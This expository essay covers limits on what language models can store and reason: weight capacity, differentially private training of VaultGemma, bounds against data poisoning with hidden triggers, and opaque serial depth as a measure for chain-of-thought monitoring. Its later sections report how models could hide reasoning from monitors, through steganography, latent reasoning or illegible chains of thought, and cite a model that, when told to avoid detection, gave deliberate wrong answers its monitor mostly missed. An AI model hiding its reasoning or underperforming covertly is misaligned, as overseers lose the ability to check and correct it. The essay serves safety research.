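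Song and Ye found that spare capacity doesn't guarantee memorisation. Small transformers learning modular division often generalised straight away, although they had room to memorise the training set. Memorisation was slower than finding the rule. By their fitted formula, memorising random labels takes about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. The formula describes small networks and isn't a law.

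A model also doesn't need to have stored a harmful text to produce one. It might find the contents with a search tool or work them out from general knowledge, as it might work out the digits of $2^{100}$. The capacity limit covers only information stored in the weights.

### The two limits and the four tests

Both limits pass test (a) because they apply to the network that developers use, with its finite precision and whatever optimiser they chose. Only the ceiling set by the precision is a law, since the measured figure of 3.6 bits is an empirical regularity.

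On test (b), the ceiling is as easy to compute as Carnot's bound, since it depends only on the number of parameters and the bits per parameter. Mutual information between layers is much harder to measure, as the information-bottleneck dispute showed. The data-processing inequality is still useful without that measurement when we know what entered a layer, as in the example of the deleted names.

Both pass test (c) because they hold for every network, including one designed by an adversary. None of the laws derived from training is that general.

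The capacity limit falls short on test (d) because it limits totals and averages but doesn't rule out any particular content. An auditor could use it to reject a claim that an 8-billion-parameter model contains a perfect copy of its 15 trillion training tokens. But to guarantee that a model cannot contain an arbitrary 1 MB document, a developer would have to keep the model below 500,000 16-bit parameters. GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 250 times as many.

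The data-processing inequality can give a more useful bound if developers deliberately narrow the channel. Suppose a model may answer only yes or no, and the timing of its answers reveals nothing. Each answer then passes on at most one bit, so copying out an arbitrary 1 MB document takes at least 8 million answers, however clever the model or the questioner. A low enough limit on the number of questions would therefore prevent this kind of leak. But the bound applies only to the amount of information, and a single "yes" could approve a dangerous action.

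## Privacy loss in differentially private training

A capacity limit caps the total a model can store, but the model could still store any single document. Differential privacy limits what anyone can find out from the model about one record, while letting the model learn a great deal from its data as a whole. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and developers have since applied it to neural networks.

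### The definition

Training involves chance. The starting weights and the batches are random, so the same dataset can produce many different models, some likelier than others. Let $M$ be a training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private* if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

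for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models. The number $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy loss*, a bound on how much one training record can change the probability of any outcome of training, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If both were zero, the data would have no effect on the model and training would be pointless.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by a privacy researcher who signs as Ted, illustrates the definition with a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant tosses a coin in private. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user therefore answers yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A single yes is only weak evidence that the person uses drugs, but the survey can still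 estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who told the truth, which suggests that about 30% of participants use drugs.

The definition also limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose someone believes with probability $p$ that a certain record was in the training data. With negligible $\delta$, Bayes' rule caps that belief after they have studied the model at

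$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{1-p+e^{\varepsilon}p}.$$

| Belief beforehand | Highest belief afterwards, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1.1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 25% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75% | 88% | 99.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 2$, someone who thinks it 50% likely that a record was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure, even if they have the weights, know every other record and have unlimited computing power. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit rises to about 99%, so the protection is weak.

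Developers want the allowance $\delta$ to be well below one divided by the number of records, because even a small $\delta$ can allow full records to be published. A procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. With a million records and $\delta$ at one in a million, it would publish one record per run on average.

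### Two rules that make privacy loss accumulate

The first rule, *post-processing*, says that nothing anyone does with the trained model can increase its privacy loss, as long as they don't go back to the private data. If $g$ is any function of the model, the event that $g(M(D))$ lands in some set $T$ is the same as the event that $M(D)$ lands in the set of models that $g$ sends to $T$. The definition already covers every set of models, so the same inequality holds for $g(M(D))$. The rule covers compressing the weights, asking the model any number of questions and trying to reconstruct training images from its weights. The data-processing inequality is similar, but it limits an average number of bits, whereas this limit applies to every outcome.

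The second rule is *composition*. If two procedures with independent randomness use the same records, the probability of a pair of outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. The factors $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$ multiply, so the losses add. A hospital that trains two models on the same patients, each at $\varepsilon = 1$, has a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 2$. The values of $\delta$ also add.

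Privacy loss is monotone and grows with each use of the data. Deleting the records afterwards doesn't reduce it, because the models trained on them have already been released. Data owners can set a limit, called a privacy budget, and stop using the data when the loss reaches it.

The total $\varepsilon$ resembles entropy, but it depends on how the network was trained, whereas entropy depends only on the current state of the gas. Two training runs could end with identical weights, one private and the other not, so nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from the weights alone.

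### Private SGD

The simplest way to make training private would be to train normally and then add noise to the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this doesn't work. Nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move the final weights, so the noise would have to allow for the worst case and would ruin the model. They put the noise into SGD instead, where one record's influence is easy to limit. Each training step has four parts:

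1. *Sample.* Include each of the $N$ records in the batch independently with probability $q$, so the batch has about $L = qN$ records.
2. *Clip.* Compute a separate gradient for each record and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(0.3, 0.4)$ stays as it is.
3. *Add noise.* Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by $L$.
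4. *Update and account.* Move the weights against the noisy gradient and add the cost of the step to the running total.

With clipping, any one record can shift the gradient sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Sampling reduces the privacy loss further because any given record is absent from most batches.

The fourth part needs care because simply adding up the losses greatly overstates the total over thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps. Simple addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ above 100, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The best general theorem at the time gave 9.34, and their own method gave 1.26. If someone starts with a 1% suspicion that a record was used, an $\varepsilon$ of 9.34 allows that suspicion to rise to 99%, while 1.26 allows a rise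 to only 3.4%. These values are all upper limits on the privacy loss of the same training run, so a better analysis can lower the reported $\varepsilon$ without any change to the model.

Their method, the *moments accountant*, uses the fact that the privacy loss of a particular outcome $o$,

$$c(o) = \ln\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]},$$

is itself random. It can be positive at one step and negative at the next, so the losses partly cancel. For each step the accountant computes

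$$\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda c(o)}\big]$$

for a range of values of $\lambda$. These quantities add across steps, and at the end the total converts back to a guarantee with $\delta = \min_\lambda e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$. For Gaussian noise without sampling, $\alpha(\lambda) = \lambda(\lambda+1)/(2\sigma^2)$ per step. A hundred steps at $\sigma = 40$ therefore cost exactly as much as one step at $\sigma = 4$. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, not with the number itself.

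Because of the post-processing rule, once the gradient is noisy, a developer can pass it to Adam, add momentum or apply weight decay without increasing the privacy loss. The analysis assumes that chance alone decides whether a record enters each batch, but Abadi and colleagues note that in practice developers shuffle the data and cut it into batches, which is faster.

### A language model trained this way

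In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with private SGD. It was then the largest open-weight model trained this way. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text.

The training data held 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. One divided by the number of sequences is about $0.8\times10^{-10}$, and $\delta$ is at least that large, so the two published numbers alone don't rule out a badly designed procedure that publishes a whole sequence. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, and the same run also satisfies the definition with a smaller $\delta$ and a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$.

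The run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and $\sigma = 0.614$. The batch is so large because averaging over more sequences reduces the noise. In the averaged gradient, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about $1.2\times10^{-6}\,C$, which over a billion coordinates gives a noise vector about $0.04\,C$ long. The averaged gradient can be at most $C$ long, so a useful signal can survive. With a batch of 500 and the same $\sigma$, the noise vector would be about $39\,C$ long, too long for the signal to be useful. More parameters also make the noise vector longer. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who worked on the model, report in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma* that private training calls for a much smaller model and a much larger batch than ordinary training.

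To test for memorisation, the developers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training text samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it matched exactly or within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but they detected no such text from VaultGemma. The formal guarantee covers all attacks, not just the kind tested here, but only up to the factor $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

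VaultGemma is a much weaker model than its ordinary counterpart. The report compares it with Gemma 3 of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

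Google's researchers describe VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Private training may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

Much of the work that followed in 2026 applies privacy to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to new data. Sinha's conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presented a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data with the software library behind VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a code-completion model. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) chooses a blend of public text for the first stage of training, then fine-tunes privately on Enron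 emails, protecting each user's emails as one unit. At $\varepsilon = 1$, its method lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by roughly 13% compared with an even blend.

Private fine-tuning needs far less computation to tolerate the noise, but the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that a model may have memorised personal details during ordinary pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them.

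### Facts that appear more than once

The privacy guarantee covers a change to one record and weakens quickly for groups. For $k$ records, applying the definition once per record gives a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If each record is a sequence and $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is 55 for two sequences and 403 for three. With a factor of 403, an initial 50% probability that a group of three sequences was in the data could rise to 99.8%.

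This matters in practice for VaultGemma because its training mixture samples some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the factor is $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million, so the bound is worthless. A long document also spans several sequences, and facts about one person may be spread over many documents. Protecting all of a user's text as a single unit would be better, as Sinha and McKenna acknowledge, but web text rarely shows who wrote what.

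VaultGemma's developers say the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The first claim is slightly overstated, since $\varepsilon = 2$ allows a single sequence to make an answer 7.4 times as likely.

A weak privacy bound for a repeated fact doesn't mean that the model will learn it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026). With ordinary fine-tuning, the models learned facts that appeared only once per pass through the data. With private training at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, they learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass for 15 passes. The group rule guarantees no protection for a fact repeated 900 times, but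 the noise still prevented the models from learning it.

Private models can make false claims about what they failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and used an automated checker to measure what share of the claims the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for the privately trained VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3, and 39.1% for GPT-2, which probably never saw those articles. In a separate comparison of fine-tuned models, human raters also judged the private model less accurate, although they often disagreed with the automated checker about individual claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital that uses private training to protect patients' records might therefore get a model that gives false information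 more often.

### Harms that don't depend on one record

Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome with and without a given record, but it doesn't limit the probabilities themselves. Suppose $S$ is the set of models that will explain how to make a nerve agent. If the instructions follow from general chemistry in thousands of textbooks, the probability that training produces a model in $S$ may be close to 1 with or without any given record. Training can then satisfy the inequality and still produce a harmful model. The same is true of a model that pursues an aim its developers didn't intend, if ordinary patterns across the data produced that aim.

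A model can also reveal personal information without breaching the guarantee. If a private model learns from medical records that smokers have a high risk of lung cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes can infer that he is at high risk. This does not breach the guarantee, because the model would have learned the same thing without his record. The guarantee also does not cover what a user types into the finished model, since that text was never in the training data.

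### Poisoned records

The group rule becomes more useful when the worry is an attacker who slips records into the training data, which is known as *data poisoning*. The attacker may want to plant a hidden trigger, for instance, so that a certain phrase switches on harmful behaviour. Let $p_0$ be the probability that training on clean data would produce a model with the attacker's chosen property. Applying the definition $k$ times limits the probability after $k$ poisoned records to

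$$p_k \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a lower bound on the number of training records an attacker must change. For any measure of how far the model falls short of the attacker's aim, the attacker must change at least $\ln\tau/\varepsilon$ records to reduce the expected shortfall by a factor of $\tau$ when $\delta = 0$. The bound holds for any attack method, including ones not yet devised.

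The bound weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. For an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance on clean data, and with negligible $\delta$, the limits are:

| Poisoned records | Highest probability at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Highest probability at $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00011% | 0.00074% |
| 3 | 0.00013% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.00016% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 0.0002% | No limit |
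| 100 | 2.2% | No limit |

At VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$, the privacy guarantee no longer gives a useful bound against seven poisoned sequences. In the worst case, a single web page would be enough if the training mixture sampled it seven times.

Real attacks may need more records than that. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and found that their attacks worked once the attacker controlled enough records, but were less effective than the theorem allows. They suspected that private training protects better than the theorem guarantees. However, their learners were much simpler than a language model, and a gap between the best known attack and the theorem's limit may only mean that a better attack exists.

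*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) shows that poisoning can also help an auditor test private SGD. If models show some recognisable behaviour in 50% of training runs with an inserted record and 1% of runs without it, the ratio is 50. Since $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, a claim of $\varepsilon = 2$ with tiny $\delta$ must be false. Such a test can expose a faulty implementation but can't confirm a correct one, and it requires many full training runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

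### How privacy loss does on the four tests

Differential privacy is the first law derived from training that passes all four tests, each with conditions. It passes (a) because the proof covers finite steps, sampled batches and any optimiser that works on the noisy gradients. It passes the tests because developers changed the training to fit the law. Ordinary SGD and Adam have no such guarantee, and most developers have little reason to switch because private training reduces capability.

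Calculating $\varepsilon$ takes only the sampling rate, the noise level, the number of steps and the chosen $\delta$, so it doesn't require understanding any of the network's hidden units. But an inspector who receives only the finished weights can't do the calculation, and has to trust the training records or watch the run. By contrast, anyone can calculate Carnot's bound by measuring two temperatures on the finished engine.

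The law is strongest on test (c) because it holds for every architecture and every dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote all the records but one. Abadi and colleagues designed their method with that attacker in mind.

It also passes (d) for one harm, the exposure of a single record, and the bound is tight enough to matter when $\varepsilon$ is around 2 or less. Extending it to widely copied material would severely limit what the model can learn. To hold the total privacy loss at 2 for a document that appears in 1,000 sequences, a developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.002$ per sequence, a thousandth of VaultGemma's, and the model would then learn very little of anything else that appears only 1,000 times.

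## How much reasoning fits between written tokens

One of the main defences against a model sabotaging its user's work is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes out before answering. This works only if the model has to write its reasoning down. In the standard architecture it partly does, because the model can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a word. Since 2026 researchers have been able to quantify this limit, which is a resource bound like the storage capacity of the weights.

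### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which produce text one token at a time. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. This is a *forward pass*. At each position in the text, a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at that position and earlier ones. The top layer's results reach the bottom layer only through the chosen token, which is added to the text for the next pass.

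A forward pass does many computations in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of steps that depend on each other, because a step that needs another's result has to happen in a later layer. A model that runs out of layers partway through a calculation has to write down an intermediate result and continue in the next pass.

Parallel work can shorten some calculations. One person adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row. A large team can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Other tasks seem hard to speed up this way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, no method can solve this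 problem in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that a transformer has to write out its reasoning to solve tasks like these.

### Circuit depth and opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed a measure of the limit from complexity theory. They didn't count layers because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more than others.

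A *circuit* breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that carry numbers. They allow two kinds of gate:

- an operation on two numbers that gives the same result however one groups a longer list, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger;
- a function of a single number made of smooth pieces, such as a ReLU.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from an input to an output. The *circuit depth* of a network $f_\theta$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

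$$\operatorname{depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\operatorname{length}(P),$$

where $C$ runs over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and $P$ over the paths in each. The circuits may not grow faster than some power of the number of parameters. Without this restriction, a gigantic table with the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and no model would appear to do any serial reasoning.

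To apply this to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the forward passes of a run into one large circuit and mark the points a person can read, such as the prompt and each written token. The *opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of dependent steps between marked points. In a transformer that writes readable tokens, this is the depth of a single forward pass, however long the text grows. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can take far more steps in total than one that writes ten, but any chain of dependent steps longer than one pass has to go through the text.

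Their smallest worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up the products | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers, in pairs) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

### The depth of real models

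The same bookkeeping works for a full language model, though it takes longer. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked through by hand, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can look back only over the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four look back over the whole text. Each of those has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 181 at the model's maximum of 32,768. Reading in a token adds 19 and producing the output adds 29, so the total is

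$$22\times169 + 4\times181 + 19 + 29 = 4{,}490.$$

Most of this comes from adding up long lists. The model represents each token as 1,152 numbers, so every sum over that list takes 11 rounds.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates the depth from a model's code in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than their hand calculations because it misses some shortcuts.

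The more interesting use of the measure is to compare designs. Write $L$ for the number of layers, $D$ for the width (how many numbers represent a token) and $T$ for the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the bound grows for several architectures, ignoring constant factors:

| Architecture | What the model carries forward without writing it | Growth of opaque serial depth |
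|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing from the top of the stack to the bottom | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, updated at every token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning, $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps | The top layer's numbers, in place of written reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Opaque memory | Stored numbers that later conversations read and rewrite | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

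In a transformer, the depth of reasoning possible between written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In a recurrent network it grows linearly, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of at least 100,000 updates. Latent reasoning multiplies the depth of a whole pass by the number of unwritten thoughts. Opaque memory is the extreme case, because a model could keep improving a stored result from one conversation to the next for as long as the system runs.

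However, the recurrent formula does not apply to every design that carries a hidden state. Mamba's updates, for example, are simple enough to regroup, like the additions above, so an equivalent circuit can process them in a tree. This circuit is only moderately deeper than a transformer's.

### Redwood Research's version

All of these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user's judgement and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through the point. The other is to consider what training pushed the point to contain. For example, a token that the model learned to produce by imitating human text should mean roughly what people take it to mean.

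Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the question about training into a fixed rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model began by learning to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and the output of other models that meet the rule all qualify.
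- Nobody has since added outputs without such an origin, such as invented tokens or raw vectors.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for another network's internal numbers.
- Training never sent gradients back through the point from later in the computation.

The last condition largely follows from the others, but Sheffield and colleagues list it because gradients could tune the point's contents to suit the next pass, regardless of what the words mean to people.

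They also simplified the gates. Any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one counts as a single gate, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer whose layers all look back over the full text, this gives

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big),$$

where $d$ is the width, $S$ the length of the text, and the brackets round up to a whole number. The first term comes from four long sums over the width, the second from a sum over the text, and 17 covers everything else.

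For a model with 60 layers, a width of $4{,}096 = 2^{12}$ and a text of $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$ tokens, each layer has a depth of $48 + 17 + 17 = 82$, so the whole model has a depth of $60\times82 = 4{,}920$. Doubling the text to 262,144 tokens adds one to each layer, or 60 in total, and a text of a billion tokens would bring the depth only to about 5,700. Doubling the width adds 240. A *looped transformer* that runs the whole stack twice before each token would have a depth of 9,840, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise the original model's depth to 4.9 million.

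Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They don't know the figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use at one time. If that pattern holds and training budgets keep growing fivefold a year, depth would double only every three to four years. Developers have made models reason longer mainly by letting them write more. A looped transformer could bring several years' worth of depth growth in a single release, and full latent reasoning would take depth far beyond that of any model so far.

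### DiffusionGemma and the meaning of "readable"

The choice of readable points has already been tested in one released model, DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026. It writes by *text diffusion*, starting with a block of 256 random tokens and revising the whole block in up to 48 passes. Each pass gives the next one the current draft, which anyone can read, and a vector for each position. That vector is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens the model is considering there, weighted by their probabilities.

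Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the DeepMind program on this model and on Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which it was adapted:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between passes is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

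The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 passes. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third, still around nine times the depth of Gemma 4.

To find out which row applies, Engels and colleagues restricted the blends to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, coding and science. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or close by, even in the earliest passes, so the blends mostly held guesses about the final text. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on published tests of how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its writing.

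This is good evidence about one model, but it has some gaps. The figure of 1.1 strictly applies to the restricted version, while the released version still passes on the full blends. Up to 15% of the surviving tokens fitted no category. The monitoring tests ran over several blocks of text, and the model passes on only finished text between blocks, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning inside one block.

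In a small experiment on such reasoning, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and replaced it once those numbers had stopped changing. Someone reading only the final text would not see the 3, although the rest of the answer depended on it.

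Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth whatever these experiments find, because nobody trained the blends to be readable by people. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability research will keep pace as models grow. Some designs feed a mixture of likely words back into the model instead of a single chosen word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count those mixtures as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, which multiplies the depth by the number of reasoning steps. Redwood's rule suits a developer deciding whether to train a model, since it gives an answer in advance. The experiments are more informative about a model that already exists, but someone has to repeat them for each new one, and Engels and colleagues expect that future diffusion models may be harder to read.

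### Loose bounds

Every depth figure so far is an upper bound. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is intractable in general, so researchers construct one circuit and count its depth.

The gap can be large. The two-layer example has a bound of 9, but it has only one input, so its output is a function of a single number made of straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as one gate, which makes the true depth 1. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues found a circuit of depth 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. They let one gate multiply two numbers by their weights and add the results, packed pairs of 16-bit numbers onto one wire, and ran some of the normalisation alongside other work. (Their general formula gives 1,976 for this model.)

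An upper bound suits a safety argument because it can't underestimate how long a chain of unwritten reasoning could be. If a circuit of depth 1,954 computes everything the model does in a pass, no chain of unwritten reasoning in that pass can need more than 1,954 steps, and finding a shallower circuit would only lower that limit.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because one bound may be tighter than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their program to argue that *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48. The program gives the opposite order in the Gemma 4 family, with a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger ordinary model,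 Gemma 4 31B. Either number could reflect how someone wrote the code. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers of secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's and put equal effort into tightening both bounds.

A long path can also be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalising calculation twice in each of its 61 layers, and each repetition adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The calculation works on 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not hide any meaningful reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and propose case-by-case exceptions. Developers who want to report a low depth will then have an incentive to claim exceptions, and outsiders would need enough detail about the architecture to check them.

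### Unreadable text at the same depth

The measure counts the steps between tokens, and under Redwood's rule a token still counts as readable even if people can no longer follow what the model writes. A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during training therefore does not raise the depth. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule because nobody could compute the depth before training if it depended on how the text turned out.

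*Reinforcement learning* can push text in that direction, because it rewards a model for solving tasks and so favours reasoning that works, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this pressure to be much weaker in current models than the influence of human text, but say this may change if developers scale it up. They also cite proofs that a transformer could in principle hide a second message in ordinary-looking sentences in a way no monitor could detect.

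One way to check for this is to paraphrase the reasoning. If the model does just as well after someone replaces its written steps with others that mean the same thing, it was probably using the meaning people see. But paraphrasing can hurt performance for other reasons, such as the loss of words of hesitation, so researchers usually let the model adapt to paraphrased text first. Sheffield and colleagues considered making legible text part of the definition but decided against it, partly because developers would then be tempted to train models to write clean-looking reasoning. That training might make the text reflect the model's actual reasoning less closely.

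### What models can do without writing

Depth is an even poorer guide to ability. A network with random weights has the same depth as a trained one but can do nothing. Training also makes models better at using a fixed number of steps, which researchers can measure by asking for answers without written reasoning. Engels and colleagues cite several such results. Newer models can chain two or three facts in a single pass, and *Think Fast*, a 2026 study by Dewi Gould and colleagues, finds that they can also complete longer tasks without a chain of thought. Some do better at mathematics when the prompt contains meaningless filler. Filler adds almost nothing to the depth, which grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, so the gain must come from more parallel work.

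The sharpest jump so far came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on competition mathematics without written reasoning and reported the result as a *time horizon*, the time humans need for problems that a model solves 50% of the time.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
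| Time horizon for mathematics, no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Kept to an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% of samples | 93% of samples |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought alone, when the prompt told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The institute ran the tests in the first two rows, and OpenAI ran the third, which used multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The institute warned that it had little time for testing and that Astra's training data may have included some of the mathematics problems, which would inflate its measured horizon.

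Depth cannot account for all of an eightfold rise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has announced that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so they consider a two- or threefold increase possible. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which would make such an increase easy. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might loop much further. Outsiders can't check any of this because no figures have been published for GPT-4 or Astra.

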